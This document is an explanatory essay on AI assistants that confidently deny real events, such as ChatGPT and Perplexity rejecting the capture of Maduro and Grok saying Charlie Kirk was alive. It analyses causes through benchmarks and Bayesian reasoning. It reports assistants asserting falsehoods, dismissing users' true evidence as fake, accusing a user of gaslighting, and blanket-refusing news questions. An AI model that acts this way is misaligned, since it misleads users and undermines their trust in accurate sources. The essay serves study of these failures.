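# Trust and epistemic dependence when AI assistants confidently deny facts

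## What is a false denial by an AI assistant?

A false denial is a statement by an AI assistant that something real does not exist or did not happen. The denial may concern a war, a phone that went on sale last month, a minor novelist, or a clause in a contract that the user has just uploaded. AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model trained on a huge body of text that contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The opposite error is fabrication, which is presenting something that does not exist as real, such as an invented court case. Few experiments isolate false denials, so most of the evidence on how people respond to them comes from studies of wrong AI answers in general.

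### The Maduro answers

A well-documented case dates from 3 January 2026. At about two in the morning, Caracas time, US helicopters flew over the city amid explosions. Hours later, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and had flown them out of the country. The magazine WIRED then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. WIRED used the free default versions of the first three because most people use those, according to *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), a report on the test in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

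Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. Its answer covered the US accusations of "narcoterrorism", the earlier military build-up in the region and the Venezuelan government's view that the operation was a pretext for gaining access to the country's oil and minerals. Claude also gave a current answer, using a web search tool.

ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro still governed Venezuela. It then explained the question by listing sources of "confusion", which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*: sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and a mix-up between sanctions or criminal charges and real military action.

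Perplexity's answer was longer but no better. It rejected the question's premise as unsupported by credible reporting, denied that any invasion had led to Maduro's capture, and attributed any "sensational claims" the user might have seen to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Only the statement that Maduro remained president was dated, "as of late 2025". In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism called the answer technically accurate because of that date. This seems too generous, because the denial of the invasion was undated and was false when the user read it.

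Accounts differ on how long the problem lasted. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a Spanish newspaper report drawing on user forums, describes ChatGPT denying the attack for most of the day and dismissing some users' screenshots of the news as fakes or rumours. Marcus ran a brief test a couple of hours after he heard from WIRED, and the problem appeared to be fixed. On 5 January the Tow Center repeated WIRED's question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. But Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, published a test the same day in which ChatGPT treated the reports of the capture as speculative, while Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok confirmed them.

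These accounts can all be true, because one product can give different people different answers on the same day, depending partly on whether it runs a web search. So a user who has received a denial cannot assume from a friend's screenshot of a correct answer that they will get one too, and a test that no longer finds the fault does not show that it is gone for everyone.

The case also doesn't represent how assistants handle news in general. In February 2026 a team writing for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) asked six commercial assistants 150 multiple-choice questions a day for two weeks, based on that day's BBC reporting. The three best systems answered between 93.7% and 95.6% correctly, but accuracy fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. The premise of WIRED's question, by contrast, was true, and two assistants rejected it. Both situations require an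 assistant to tell true premises from false ones, and the audit suggests that even systems that do very well on plain questions are much worse at this. Multiple-choice questions probably also leave less room than open ones for an answer like "That didn't happen".

### Four ways to respond

When a user asks about something that may or may not be real, the assistant can say that it is real, as Gemini did, or deny it, as ChatGPT and Perplexity did. It can also abstain by saying that it does not know, or search before it answers.

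Searching is on this list because it changes what the answer is based on, although an assistant that has searched must still affirm, deny or abstain. After a search, the assistant can draw on that morning's reports as well as the text from its training and whatever the user has typed or uploaded. Users have little say in whether the assistant searches, and the Tow Center notes that AI companies do not disclose how their products decide when to do so.

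None of the four assistants in WIRED's test abstained, but in an older case another assistant, Meta AI, produced both abstentions and denials. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, Meta set Meta AI to give a generic reply that it could not provide any information about the event. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global policy, explained in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024) that Meta preferred this to wrong answers at a time of great confusion and conflicting information. He also admitted that in a small number of cases Meta AI had gone on to assert that the shooting didn't happen.

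The abstentions also caused trouble. Cercone and Swann (2024), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that some social media users accused Meta's assistant of hiding information about the attempt on Trump's life. When an assistant says it has no information about the biggest story of the week, its answer looks like the result of a policy, and in this case it was. Abstention is the safer error when the assistant might otherwise deny a real event, but users will not always see it as modesty.

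An assistant that says "I have no record of this" is abstaining. It is describing its data, and the statement can be true even if the event happened. Saying "This did not happen" is a denial, a claim about the world that is false if the event happened. To infer the denial from the missing record, the assistant must assume that its data would show the event if it had happened. That assumption is very safe for a major battle in 1815, doubtful for the printing of a pamphlet in fifty copies, and wrong for anything that happened this morning.

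In practice, assistants conflate a lack of reports that an event happened with evidence that it did not. In September 2025 a gunman killed the US activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Futurism reported that when users of the social network X asked Grok about it, the assistant first described Kirk as fine, later acknowledged his death, and by the next morning was again saying he was alive. It gave as its reason that "no credible reports confirm his death", although such reports existed. NDTV's *From 'Still Alive' To 'Satirical'* (2025) recounts that Perplexity's own X account made the same error a day after the killing, posting that Kirk was never shot. Perplexity's answer on Maduro also moved from a supposed lack of credible reporting to the claim that there had been no invasion.

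An assistant that has not searched can truthfully output the careful statement "I have no record of this" about a widely reported event. The statement is informative only if the user also knows which sources the assistant checked.

### Trust, reliance and dependence

Several ordinary words have narrower meanings in the study of how people use AI.

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which the user expects the assistant to be right. A man who assumes that ChatGPT's answers about train times are correct trusts it, even if he never takes a train. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting or acting on what the assistant says. A woman who doubts the answer, but goes to the station at the stated time because she has no time to check, relies on the assistant without trusting it much.

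Large numbers of people can depend on AI assistants without fully trusting them. About 10% of Americans now get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, according to the Social Science Research Council. Among US adults who do, about half reported seeing information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third had trouble telling true claims from false ones. Many people evidently keep using a source they think has given them false information. But the survey recorded impressions, which false denials would distort. A reader whom ChatGPT had convinced that Maduro was still in office would have had no inaccuracy to report, while a reader who wrongly disbelieved Gemini would have reported one.

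Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong. A student over-relies if she deletes a true sentence about Maduro's capture from her essay because an assistant denied the event. Under-reliance means rejecting the assistant when it is right. A shopper under-relies if he spends an evening looking for a camera after the assistant has correctly told him it was never made. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes, which is hard because a user typically asks when she does not know the answer.

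Calibration is how closely stated or felt confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If an assistant gives a hundred answers about shop opening hours, states 90% confidence in each, and gets ninety right, its stated confidence is well calibrated. A user who feels sure of every answer she accepts is overconfident if a fifth of them are wrong. Almost everyone would read a denial such as "That didn't happen" as confident, even though it states no percentage.

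Epistemic dependence means holding beliefs on another's word without being able to check them, or without trying to. This is not wrong in itself, and people need to depend on doctors, encyclopaedias and the evening news in this way. A tenant who asks an assistant whether her lease has a break clause, and never opens the lease, depends on the assistant for that belief, but she could discover a false denial by reading the lease. A reader who asks whether a certain passage occurs in a medieval manuscript, in a language she cannot read, can check the answer only by finding another expert, so she could go on believing a false denial for years.

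### Why a denial is harder to notice than a fabrication

A fabrication gives the user something to look up. An invented citation comes with an author, a title and perhaps a journal, and a user who searches for it and finds nothing has good reason to think that the assistant made it up. Users can check wrong attributions of real articles in much the same way. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested several chatbots for Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 by having them cite articles. According to FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025), the chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, and Perplexity got 37% wrong. But when an answer names an article, a user can compare it with the article itself.

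A denial gives the user no title or link to check, so she has only the name or partial memory she brought to the conversation. If she searches for that, an empty result would have exposed a fabrication, but it seems to confirm a denial, even though the thing may only be obscure or she may have the name slightly wrong.

A false denial is also harder to discover than a fabrication, because people who believe a denial mostly drop the matter. A traveller who follows a recommendation for a fabricated restaurant finds out when they arrive and it isn't there. This is ground-truth feedback, which means learning from a source other than the assistant whether its answer was correct. If the assistant instead says that a real restaurant doesn't exist, the traveller eats somewhere else and never finds out about the error.

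The Maduro answers also made checking less likely to help. ChatGPT and Perplexity both gave users a reason to discount contrary evidence before they had looked for it. If sensational headlines and misinformation explain the reports, finding more reports proves little. The users in Levante-EMV's account who produced screenshots ran into this problem.

This argument is based on what each error leaves the user to work with, not on a measurement of how often people notice either one, and it has exceptions. On 3 January anyone who turned on a television could see that ChatGPT was wrong, so that denial was easier to catch than many plausible fake footnotes. The argument is strongest when the subject is obscure, the user's own memory of it is weak, or the assistant is the only source she will consult.

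Error counts also do not show how rare false denials are. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in assistants' answers over five months, and most of the examples it describes are fakes that an assistant accepted as real. But Full Fact asked about fake content and false claims already in circulation, and a question about a fake gives an assistant little opportunity to deny something true.

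The Tow Center worries that a false denial can do more than leave a user with one wrong belief. Perplexity's answer implied that a correctly informed user had been misled, and such outputs "risk persuading users that they have been manipulated". A user who is persuaded of this loses some confidence in the news outlets that got the story right, and trusts them less on the next story. This is a judgement, which the Tow Center introduces with "in our view". It examined what the assistants wrote but did not measure what readers came to believe.

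Some observed cases point in a similar direction. DFRLab is a research group that tracks online disinformation. Its *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) describes X users who cited answers, allegedly from Meta AI and Grok, to support conspiracy theories about the shooting. One user said they had asked Grok for the odds that the gunman had also appeared in a video by the investment firm BlackRock. People who ask such a question may well have already believed the theory, so the cases do not establish that the assistants persuaded anyone.

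The complaints about Meta AI suggest that users can also become suspicious of the company behind an assistant. Those users were sure that someone had shot at Trump, and they criticized Meta when its assistant would not discuss it. The Tow Center's worry applies better to a person who has seen one headline, is unsure about it, and asks an assistant whether it is true.

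## Why do assistants deny things that are true?

When ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro, it lacked information about the event for two reasons. The version that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024, according to the Tow Center's article in CJR (the Columbia Journalism Review), so its training text ended more than a year before the raid. It also answered without a web search, which would have supplied the news. These reasons don't fully explain why ChatGPT output "That didn't happen" instead of "I don't know".

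### Reading a partial record as a complete one

Suppose a parent asks a school secretary whether a Ms Okafor works there. If the name is missing from the payroll, which lists every employee, the secretary can answer no. If she has only the sign-in sheet from Monday's training session and the name isn't on it, she should say she doesn't know, because Ms Okafor may have been off sick.

Database researchers distinguish two ways of reading a list. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the list is taken to be false, which suits a payroll because it should include every employee. Under the open-world assumption, anything missing is unknown, which suits a sign-in sheet because some people forget to sign. An assistant's training data are much more like the sign-in sheet, and many false denials seem to result from treating whatever is missing from the data as false.

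A complete list can also be the wrong one to check. A full roster of the maths department would omit Ms Okafor if she teaches only French.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether language models can tell these cases apart. Its rule compares the scope of the question, S(q), such as everyone who works at the school, with the scope that the evidence covers, S(E). A "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) lies inside S(E), written S(q) ⊆ S(E).

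In every item of the test, the evidence doesn't mention the thing in question. The model must choose either Certified-Negative, which means that the evidence justifies a "no", or Unknown. Min and colleagues call an unjustified "no" over-closure and an unnecessary "unknown" under-closure. An over-closed answer may still be true, because the missing thing may not exist. But a false denial drawn from a partial record is always over-closure.

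The main part of the test has 2,500 matched pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same question and the same facts, and only the coverage differs. For example, one might present a list of paper titles as the full index of a conference, while the other presents the same titles as the top twenty results of a keyword search. A model that always gives the same label gets one member of each pair right, so the most telling score is how often it gets both. These are the results when the prompt did not explain the rule:

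| Model | "No" when the evidence didn't justify it | "Unknown" when the evidence justified "no" | Both members of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 23% |

All three models erred towards "no". Gemma got both answers in a pair right slightly less often than the 25% expected from random guessing.

Partial lists caused more errors than complete lists with too narrow a scope. Haiku got both answers right in 69% of the pairs where the weaker evidence was complete but too narrow, like the maths roster, but in only 26% of those where it was partial, like the sign-in sheet. In the hardest items, the model had to infer from the kind of source that the evidence was partial. The models correctly answered Unknown on these items at most 28% of the time under any of the four main prompts. Explaining the rule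 and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the overall scores a great deal but hardly helped with these items. This is discouraging, because an ordinary question about the news gives the model no sign that its training data are partial.

Min and colleagues also had the models write out the scope of the question, how much the evidence covered, and a final judgement. When the judgement was wrong, the earliest mistake was most often in the description of what the evidence covered, and the wrong "no" or "unknown" followed from it.

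The pattern is less uniform on real documents. When the models were given partial lists of titles from computational linguistics conferences, with no explanation of the rule, Qwen correctly answered Unknown 74% of the time, Haiku 20% and Gemma less than 1%. But Qwen also answered Unknown to about two thirds of the questions it could have answered from a complete list it was given.

The study tested three fairly small models and put the evidence in the prompt, so it applies most directly to questions about uploaded files. Many assistants handle a long contract by retrieving a few passages. If those passages contain no break clause and the assistant answers that the contract has none, it has made the same mistake.

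A model's training text shapes its numerical parameters. When the model answers a question about the wider world, it can't search that text like a list, and no index returns "no match" when something is missing. So a model can fail to produce a fact that was in its training data.

In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg reports a small preregistered study (he published its plan and predictions before collecting data) of about 2,250 calls to Anthropic's Claude models, mostly about sitcoms and other fiction. Web search was off for the memory tests. When he described a real but obscure episode of the sitcom Frasier, Claude Fable 5 answered in two or three of five tries that it knew of no episode with that plot. In other tries it described the episode correctly. Taken literally, "no episode I know of" is an abstention, but shubhamg reads it as a denial, and many users probably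 would too.

### A record with a blurred edge

To interpret its incomplete training data correctly, a model needs some estimate of where the data ends, and models often give the wrong date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a large set of models on 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025 and looked for dates after which the quality of the answers dropped sharply. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the drop came in September 2023. OpenAI gives the cutoff as July 2024, but the model gave September 2021 when asked.

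A model's training data may also thin out long before its cutoff date. Claude Sonnet 4's answers were worse for events after February 2023, and worse again for those after December 2024. It declined to answer 29% of questions about events before February 2023, 47% between then and December 2024, and 95% after that. Anthropic gives the cutoff as a single date, January 2025, which doesn't show this decline. A user who asked about something from mid-2024 was within the official range, but the model declined almost half the questions about that period.

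Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer questions past the edge of their knowledge. After the last drop in accuracy, Google's small Gemma 3-4B declined only 13% of the questions, GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%, xAI's Grok 4 declined 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompt told them not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. The 99% rate therefore shows that a model can abstain when the user invites it to, but someone who simply asks what happened yesterday doesn't give that instruction.

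These refusals are abstentions, not denials. The replies that did attempt an answer could be lucky guesses, fabrications or denials, and LLMLagBench doesn't separate them. It may even reward some denials. For example, the boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model asked for the date might answer that he is still alive, and that the automatic grader could score this highly because it sounds reasonable.

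The payroll comparison may not fully explain the Foreman example. A model may say that Foreman is still alive because its training data includes decades of newspapers and websites that described him as a living person, rather than because it lacks reports of his death. The same sources described Maduro as the president of Venezuela. Having so much text that contradicts the news probably makes a model especially likely to deny deaths, captures and resignations. The closed-world assumption better explains a denial that some minor novelist ever existed.

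### No search runs

Old training data would matter much less if assistants always searched before they answered. WIRED called the wrong answers about Maduro "expected behavior" because a model's cutoff date limits what it can report. The Tow Center disagrees. If the cutoff were the cause, ChatGPT should have given the outdated answer every time, but on 5 January it searched the web and answered the same question correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

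This is a good argument that the cutoff doesn't fully explain the denials. It doesn't show exactly what changed, because OpenAI could have altered the product's settings in the meantime, and Marcus had already found that the problem seemed to be fixed a few hours after WIRED's test.

Assistants don't search every time because live searches use more computing power and slow down the answer. CJR explains that companies instead rely on automated routing, which uses signals from the prompt and its context to determine whether a question needs extra tools. The routing can go wrong if, for instance, the system treats the training data as sufficient.

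The router could fail to search when a question is about a surprising recent event. A word like "today" or "latest" gives it a reason to search, but "Why did the United States invade Venezuela?" contains no such word. If the model's training text ends in 2024, this looks like a history question with a mistake in it. The system needs to search because the event is recent, but it may not be able to detect that without searching.

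Perplexity gave a different account of its error. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that something about the wording or context led the product to use less computing on the question, so the answer may have relied on stale data. If so, the system used less computing on a question that required current information. This is a company's explanation of its own failure, and outsiders have no obvious way to check it. Dwyer's account, as relayed by the Tow Center, also doesn't explain why the question looked fraudulent. Perhaps the event was so improbable that a sincere question about it resembled a hoax.

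shubhamg measured the decision to search more directly. He asked Claude models about an episode of the sitcom Seinfeld in which Jerry, the main character, takes a lie-detector test, and offered them a search tool that they could use or ignore. The tool was a decoy, so he recorded only whether the model tried to search or began to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to search all 48 times. This was just as well, because without the tool it had failed to name Jerry in any of 36 attempts at a plain version of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 answered from memory 45 times out of 48, and 18 of those answers were wrong.

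Opus 4.8 rarely checked a memory that was often wrong. But the experiment used only one question, about a sitcom episode from 1995, and a model may well search more readily for news. When shubhamg tested the newer Claude Opus 5 with plenty of computing allowed for reasoning, the bare model tried to search every time, but only 17% of the time when he added the standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer app. This effect of product settings seems more likely to carry over to other questions. Users of the app normally see neither those instructions nor how they affect the answer.

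A missing search still doesn't explain a denial, because an assistant can fail to search and then abstain.

### Rejecting premises that are true

Assistants need to reject some of what users take for granted. If someone asks when Canada adopted the euro, the assistant should point out that it never did, because accepting the premise would mean inventing a date.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, show how much a question's wording can increase fabrication. They created more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real names. Six widely used models treated these things as real 16% of the time on average when asked whether they existed, and 33% of the time when asked what the names meant, a question that presupposes there is something to explain.

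Developers have good reason to train models to challenge false premises, but the habit can spread to true ones. For a model whose training data end in 2024, the true claim "the United States captured Maduro" and the false claim "Canada adopted the euro" are both surprising and conflict with nearly everything in that data. If training has rewarded the model for answering "that didn't happen" to such claims, it may give the same answer to the true one.

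This is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for it is indirect. Jung and Gonen found a related trade-off in abstention with their PhantomBench test. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B were the best at abstaining when a concept didn't exist, but they also tended to abstain more often on common, real concepts. Part of their success may therefore come from a general tendency to hold back, which means users miss some answers the model could have given.

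This matters most for rare concepts. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, type of question and dataset. Rates for non-existent concepts correlated strongly with those for rare real ones (0.755, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and much less with those for common real ones (0.322). So it is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether a conference is real but mentioned only a few times on the web, or one that Jung and Gonen made up.

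PhantomBench's measure seems to blur the difference between abstaining on a real but rare concept and denying that it exists. When the question is "Does X exist?" and X is invented, a flat "no" appears to count as abstaining, which is reasonable because the answer is correct. If the same rule applies to real concepts, a false denial also counts as abstaining. Some of the apparent caution about real things could then be false denials, but the published rates don't show how much.

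The benchmark also relies on a closed-world assumption. Jung and Gonen classed a name as non-existent if it had no exact match in a collection of web text and other documents containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This inference is safe for a phrase like "entermolecule chemistry", but they acknowledge that a few of the names may still belong to something real and that the collection ends in 2023.

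Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models in August 2026 with web search switched off and found a compatible pattern. Their 3,000 questions include 750 about invented things, 750 about events after the models' cutoffs and 750 about obscure but true facts. Models that scored well on one of these groups generally scored well on the other two, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Because the score gives substantial credit for abstaining and hedging, the most likely explanation is that models that abstain or hedge about invented things also do so about real things that are very new or obscure.

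This study classifies each response as an abstention, a hedged answer, a confident correct answer or a confident wrong answer. Flatly denying that a real election took place would count as a confident wrong answer, and so would inventing its result. LLMLagBench, PhantomBench and this benchmark all put false denials into broader categories, so none of them measures how often assistants deny real things.

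shubhamg's test comes closer to the spillover itself, because he put the same fact to a model in different ways. When he asked an open question about the sinking of the liner Empress of Ireland, the model stated a documented finding plainly. When he asserted that same finding himself, the model disputed it in five tries out of five, by calling it merely alleged or by asking for sources. On two questions about fiction, the model rejected a true statement as something it couldn't verify. Yet when he asserted a false version, it corrected him with the very fact it had just rejected.

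Missing data can't explain these cases, because the model produced the fact when shubhamg asked in another way. It denied the fact when a user asserted it. He attributes this to a reflex to correct the user, which he traces to training meant to stop models from simply agreeing with people. But he did not compare a model before and after such training, so his data show the behaviour but not its origin.

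The user's phrasing can matter a lot, as the lie-detector question shows. When shubhamg asked about the scene in a hasty, misspelt message that correctly mentioned Jerry, Opus 4.8 told him in 19 of 30 tries that the character was George, Jerry's friend and the show's habitual liar. When a clearly worded question asked who took the test, it made one mistake in 180 tries. shubhamg suggests that George is the more "fluent" answer because the plot suits his character so well. Messy wording had no such effect on five better-known facts, so it seems to amplify an existing weakness. Opus 5 made the same wrong correction in only 2 of 30 tries.

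A model can resist false premises without also rejecting true ones, at least for the eight facts tested in one comparison. Fable 5 made neither mistake. Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected a true statement in 6 of 40 tries and went along with a false one in 5 of 40. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, wrongly corrected a true statement in 1 of 40 tries and went along with a false one in 6 of 40. Opus 4.8 was therefore much more likely than Opus 4.7 to reject true statements, but barely better at resisting false ones. Fable 5's good record doesn't extend to everything, since it also couldn't place the Frasier episode.

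These findings come from one person's small study of one company's models. Many conditions had only five to fifteen samples, and the strongest results depend on a single Seinfeld question. Claude models did most of the grading, and shubhamg spot-checked it. He had dropped an earlier automatic grader that kept producing false findings, partly because it looked for wrong names and so missed responses that rejected a true statement without naming anyone. The study shows that the failure occurs, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to assistants in general.

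### Dismissing the user's evidence as fake

Users often try to correct a false denial, and sometimes the assistant rejects the correction too. The best-known example involves Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, got access a day early and told the model that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date and suggested he was deliberately misleading it.

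Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes the model's confusion to training data that ended in 2024 and the lack of an internet connection at the start of the conversation. The model accused Karpathy of trickery and gaslighting, but accepted the date and apologised once it had access to current information. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes a line from its reply, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now".

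These reports all describe one conversation and don't measure how often this happens, but they show how a model can keep denying a fact despite evidence. If the model assumes it is 2024, it must conclude that a document from 2025 is a mistake, a fiction or a forgery. It can explain away every further document in the same way, so more evidence of the same kind doesn't help.

The model's suspicion is partly justified. Users can type or upload anything, and some try to deceive assistants with invented news or forged documents. A model whose training data end in 2024 has little basis for distinguishing a genuine article from 2025 from a well-made fake. A search tool provides information that the user didn't write, which may be why current information settled the matter when Karpathy's proofs had not. This difference would also explain why ChatGPT dismissed some users' screenshots of the attack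 on Caracas as fakes, as Levante-EMV reported, when a single search would have confirmed them.

Gemini 2.5 did this before Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user describes sharing a picture from a security camera and being told that the year on it was wrong. The user played along and eventually got the model to accept the evidence while keeping the wrong date, through a story in which it was still April 2024 and the user was somehow sending information from 2025.

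Another user in the thread found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date on Google's consumer website, but in AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, it insisted that it was May 2024. Someone replied that this was expected, because the consumer version can use tools to look up the date.

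## How much should a denial change what someone believes?

Someone who reads "That didn't happen" usually can't tell whether the assistant searched the web or how much its training data covered the subject. How much the denial should change her belief depends on three numbers, only one of which is based on what she already knew.

### Bayes' rule for a denial

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Let p be the probability that the user gave to the thing being real before she asked. Let f be how often the assistant denies things of that kind when they are real, and t how often it denies them when they are not. After a denial, the probability that the thing is real is

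P(exists | denial) = p·f / (p·f + (1 − p)·t)

The top of the fraction covers false denials and the bottom covers all denials, so the result is the chance that this denial is false.

The assistant's denial rates in this example are invented. Suppose it denies 90% of things that don't exist, so t = 0.9. This is plausible, since denials and abstentions together made up 84% of the answers when Jung and Gonen asked models whether made-up things existed. Suppose it also denies 5% of real things that are old and well documented, such as nineteenth-century battles, but 60% of real events from after its knowledge cutoff.

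A user with no idea either way starts at p = 0.5. If she asked about a battle, the denial lowers the probability that the claim is true to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.45), or about 5%, and she can reasonably drop the matter. If she asked about this morning's news, the probability falls only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.45), or 40%, not far from where she began. Another user has already read several reports and starts at p = 0.95.

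| Probability that the thing is real, after a denial | Old, well-documented matter (f = 0.05) | Recent event (f = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| No idea beforehand (p = 0.5) | 5% | 40% |
| Has read several reports (p = 0.95) | 51% | 93% |

A well-read user should go back to her sources if an assistant denies that a historical battle happened, but she has almost no reason to change her mind if it denies a recent event.

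Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use a version of the rule that separates the user's contribution from the source's. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. For a denial, this ratio is f/t, which is 1/18 for the battle and 2/3 for the recent event. The well-read user's 95% is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1, and multiplying these by 1/18 leaves her with roughly even odds.

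If an assistant denies real and unreal things equally often, the ratio is 1 and a denial carries no information. The answers to shubhamg's two questions about fiction came close to this, and only the correction with the second rejection could have given a user any information.

The weight of a denial therefore depends on f, which depends on coverage, and a user can't judge coverage from the wording. ChatGPT could say "That didn't happen" equally flatly about an imaginary battle and the raid on Caracas. A user who thinks the assistant's coverage is equally likely to be good (f = 0.05) or poor (f = 0.6) should use the average, 0.325. The denial then lowers her confidence that the event happened from 50% to 27%, or from 95% to 87% if she has read the reports.

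The user can also get p, the probability they gave before the denial, wrong. Hearing of something by name is some evidence that it is real, so many people who ask should start above 0.5. But reports can be wrong, and many can repeat the same mistake. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention that Der Spiegel put an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, when he was still alive. Ten posts repeating that obituary would not have justified a p of 0.95 that he had died.

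### When a lack of evidence counts as evidence

An assistant that moves from "I have no record of this" to "This did not happen" is making an argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Logic textbooks list this as a fallacy, but people often argue this way sensibly. For example, if a timetable doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, a passenger can conclude that the train doesn't stop there.

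The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples of this argument are weak arguments of a legitimate kind. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) explain that "This drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects appeared in the tests" is a good argument if the tests would probably have detected such effects. A test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects something that is there. The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved otherwise fails because nobody has a sensitive test for ghosts, and because ghosts are improbable to begin with.

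An assistant that answers from memory resembles such a test. If it never abstained, f would be the share of real things that it misses, which is 1 minus its sensitivity.

Hahn and colleagues also show that the closed-world assumption can hold to a degree. Suppose the organiser of an office picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this is no evidence that he is coming. If everybody has replied, he is coming. Between these extremes, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. Similarly, a model's training data contain most of the relevant records for 2015 and none for last week, so the lack of a record is better evidence against an event in 2015 than against one last week.

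People seem to make this kind of adjustment when they know where the evidence came from. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Positive arguments scored only a little higher than negative ones (4.53 against 4.27), but the source made a much larger difference. Evidence from a reliable source, such as a research body, scored 5.58, and evidence from a poor one, such as television interviews with passers-by, scored 3.21. In a second experiment, 72 students gave the same form of argument widely different ratings depending on whether it was based on a library catalogue, a newspaper archive, hospital notes or a train timetable. Neither experiment involved AI, and participants in both knew the source, which a person reading a denial in a chat window often doesn't.

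Some philosophers doubt that probability explains every good argument from ignorance. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* points to convincing arguments in which one cannot assume that a true claim would be known. A newspaper's rule against printing unconfirmed deaths might be an example, since it is sensible even if confirmation often takes a day. But the rule only justifies leaving out a death, not reporting that the person is alive, which is roughly what Grok did with Charlie Kirk.

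An abstention can be evidence too. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, distinguish three results of a database search: yes, no, and nothing found. Finding nothing should change a belief only if the likelihood of that result depends on whether the claim is true. They tested this by asking 95 students to rate an applicant for a mathematics degree. When the applicant's maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, the ratings fell. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term had no reliable effect. The teacher would have mentioned a talent for maths, but the tutor might not have known about one.

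If an assistant answers "I don't know" to every question about the past month, whether or not what the user asks about is real, the answer gives the user no reason to change her belief. Meta AI's generic reply about the July 2024 shooting was an exception, because Meta introduced it in response to the shooting. Anyone who knew of the policy could have treated the refusal to answer as evidence that the shooting had happened.

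The users who accused Meta of hiding information made a different inference, one that Young and colleagues have studied in people. Their 325 participants read about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Most took the silence as a sign that the answer was unwelcome. They drew this conclusion more strongly when the politician was the finance minister than when he was a junior member of parliament who might not know. Similarly, a user who assumes that an assistant has today's news will look for a motive behind its silence, while one who knows that it lacks the news can attribute the silence to that.

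### "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now"

For general knowledge and news, sensitivity depends on how information reaches a person. A Londoner who has heard nothing about an earthquake in Paris last week, for example, concludes that there wasn't one. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has analysed the conditions this familiar inference depends on in his book *Relying on Others* (2010) and in a chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*.

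Pedersen and Kallestrup list the five conditions that, in Goldberg's view, make such a belief reliable:

- Some source follows the subject.
- The source reliably discovers and reports what happens.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- The person has come across no report of the event.
- The person would have come across a report if there had been one.

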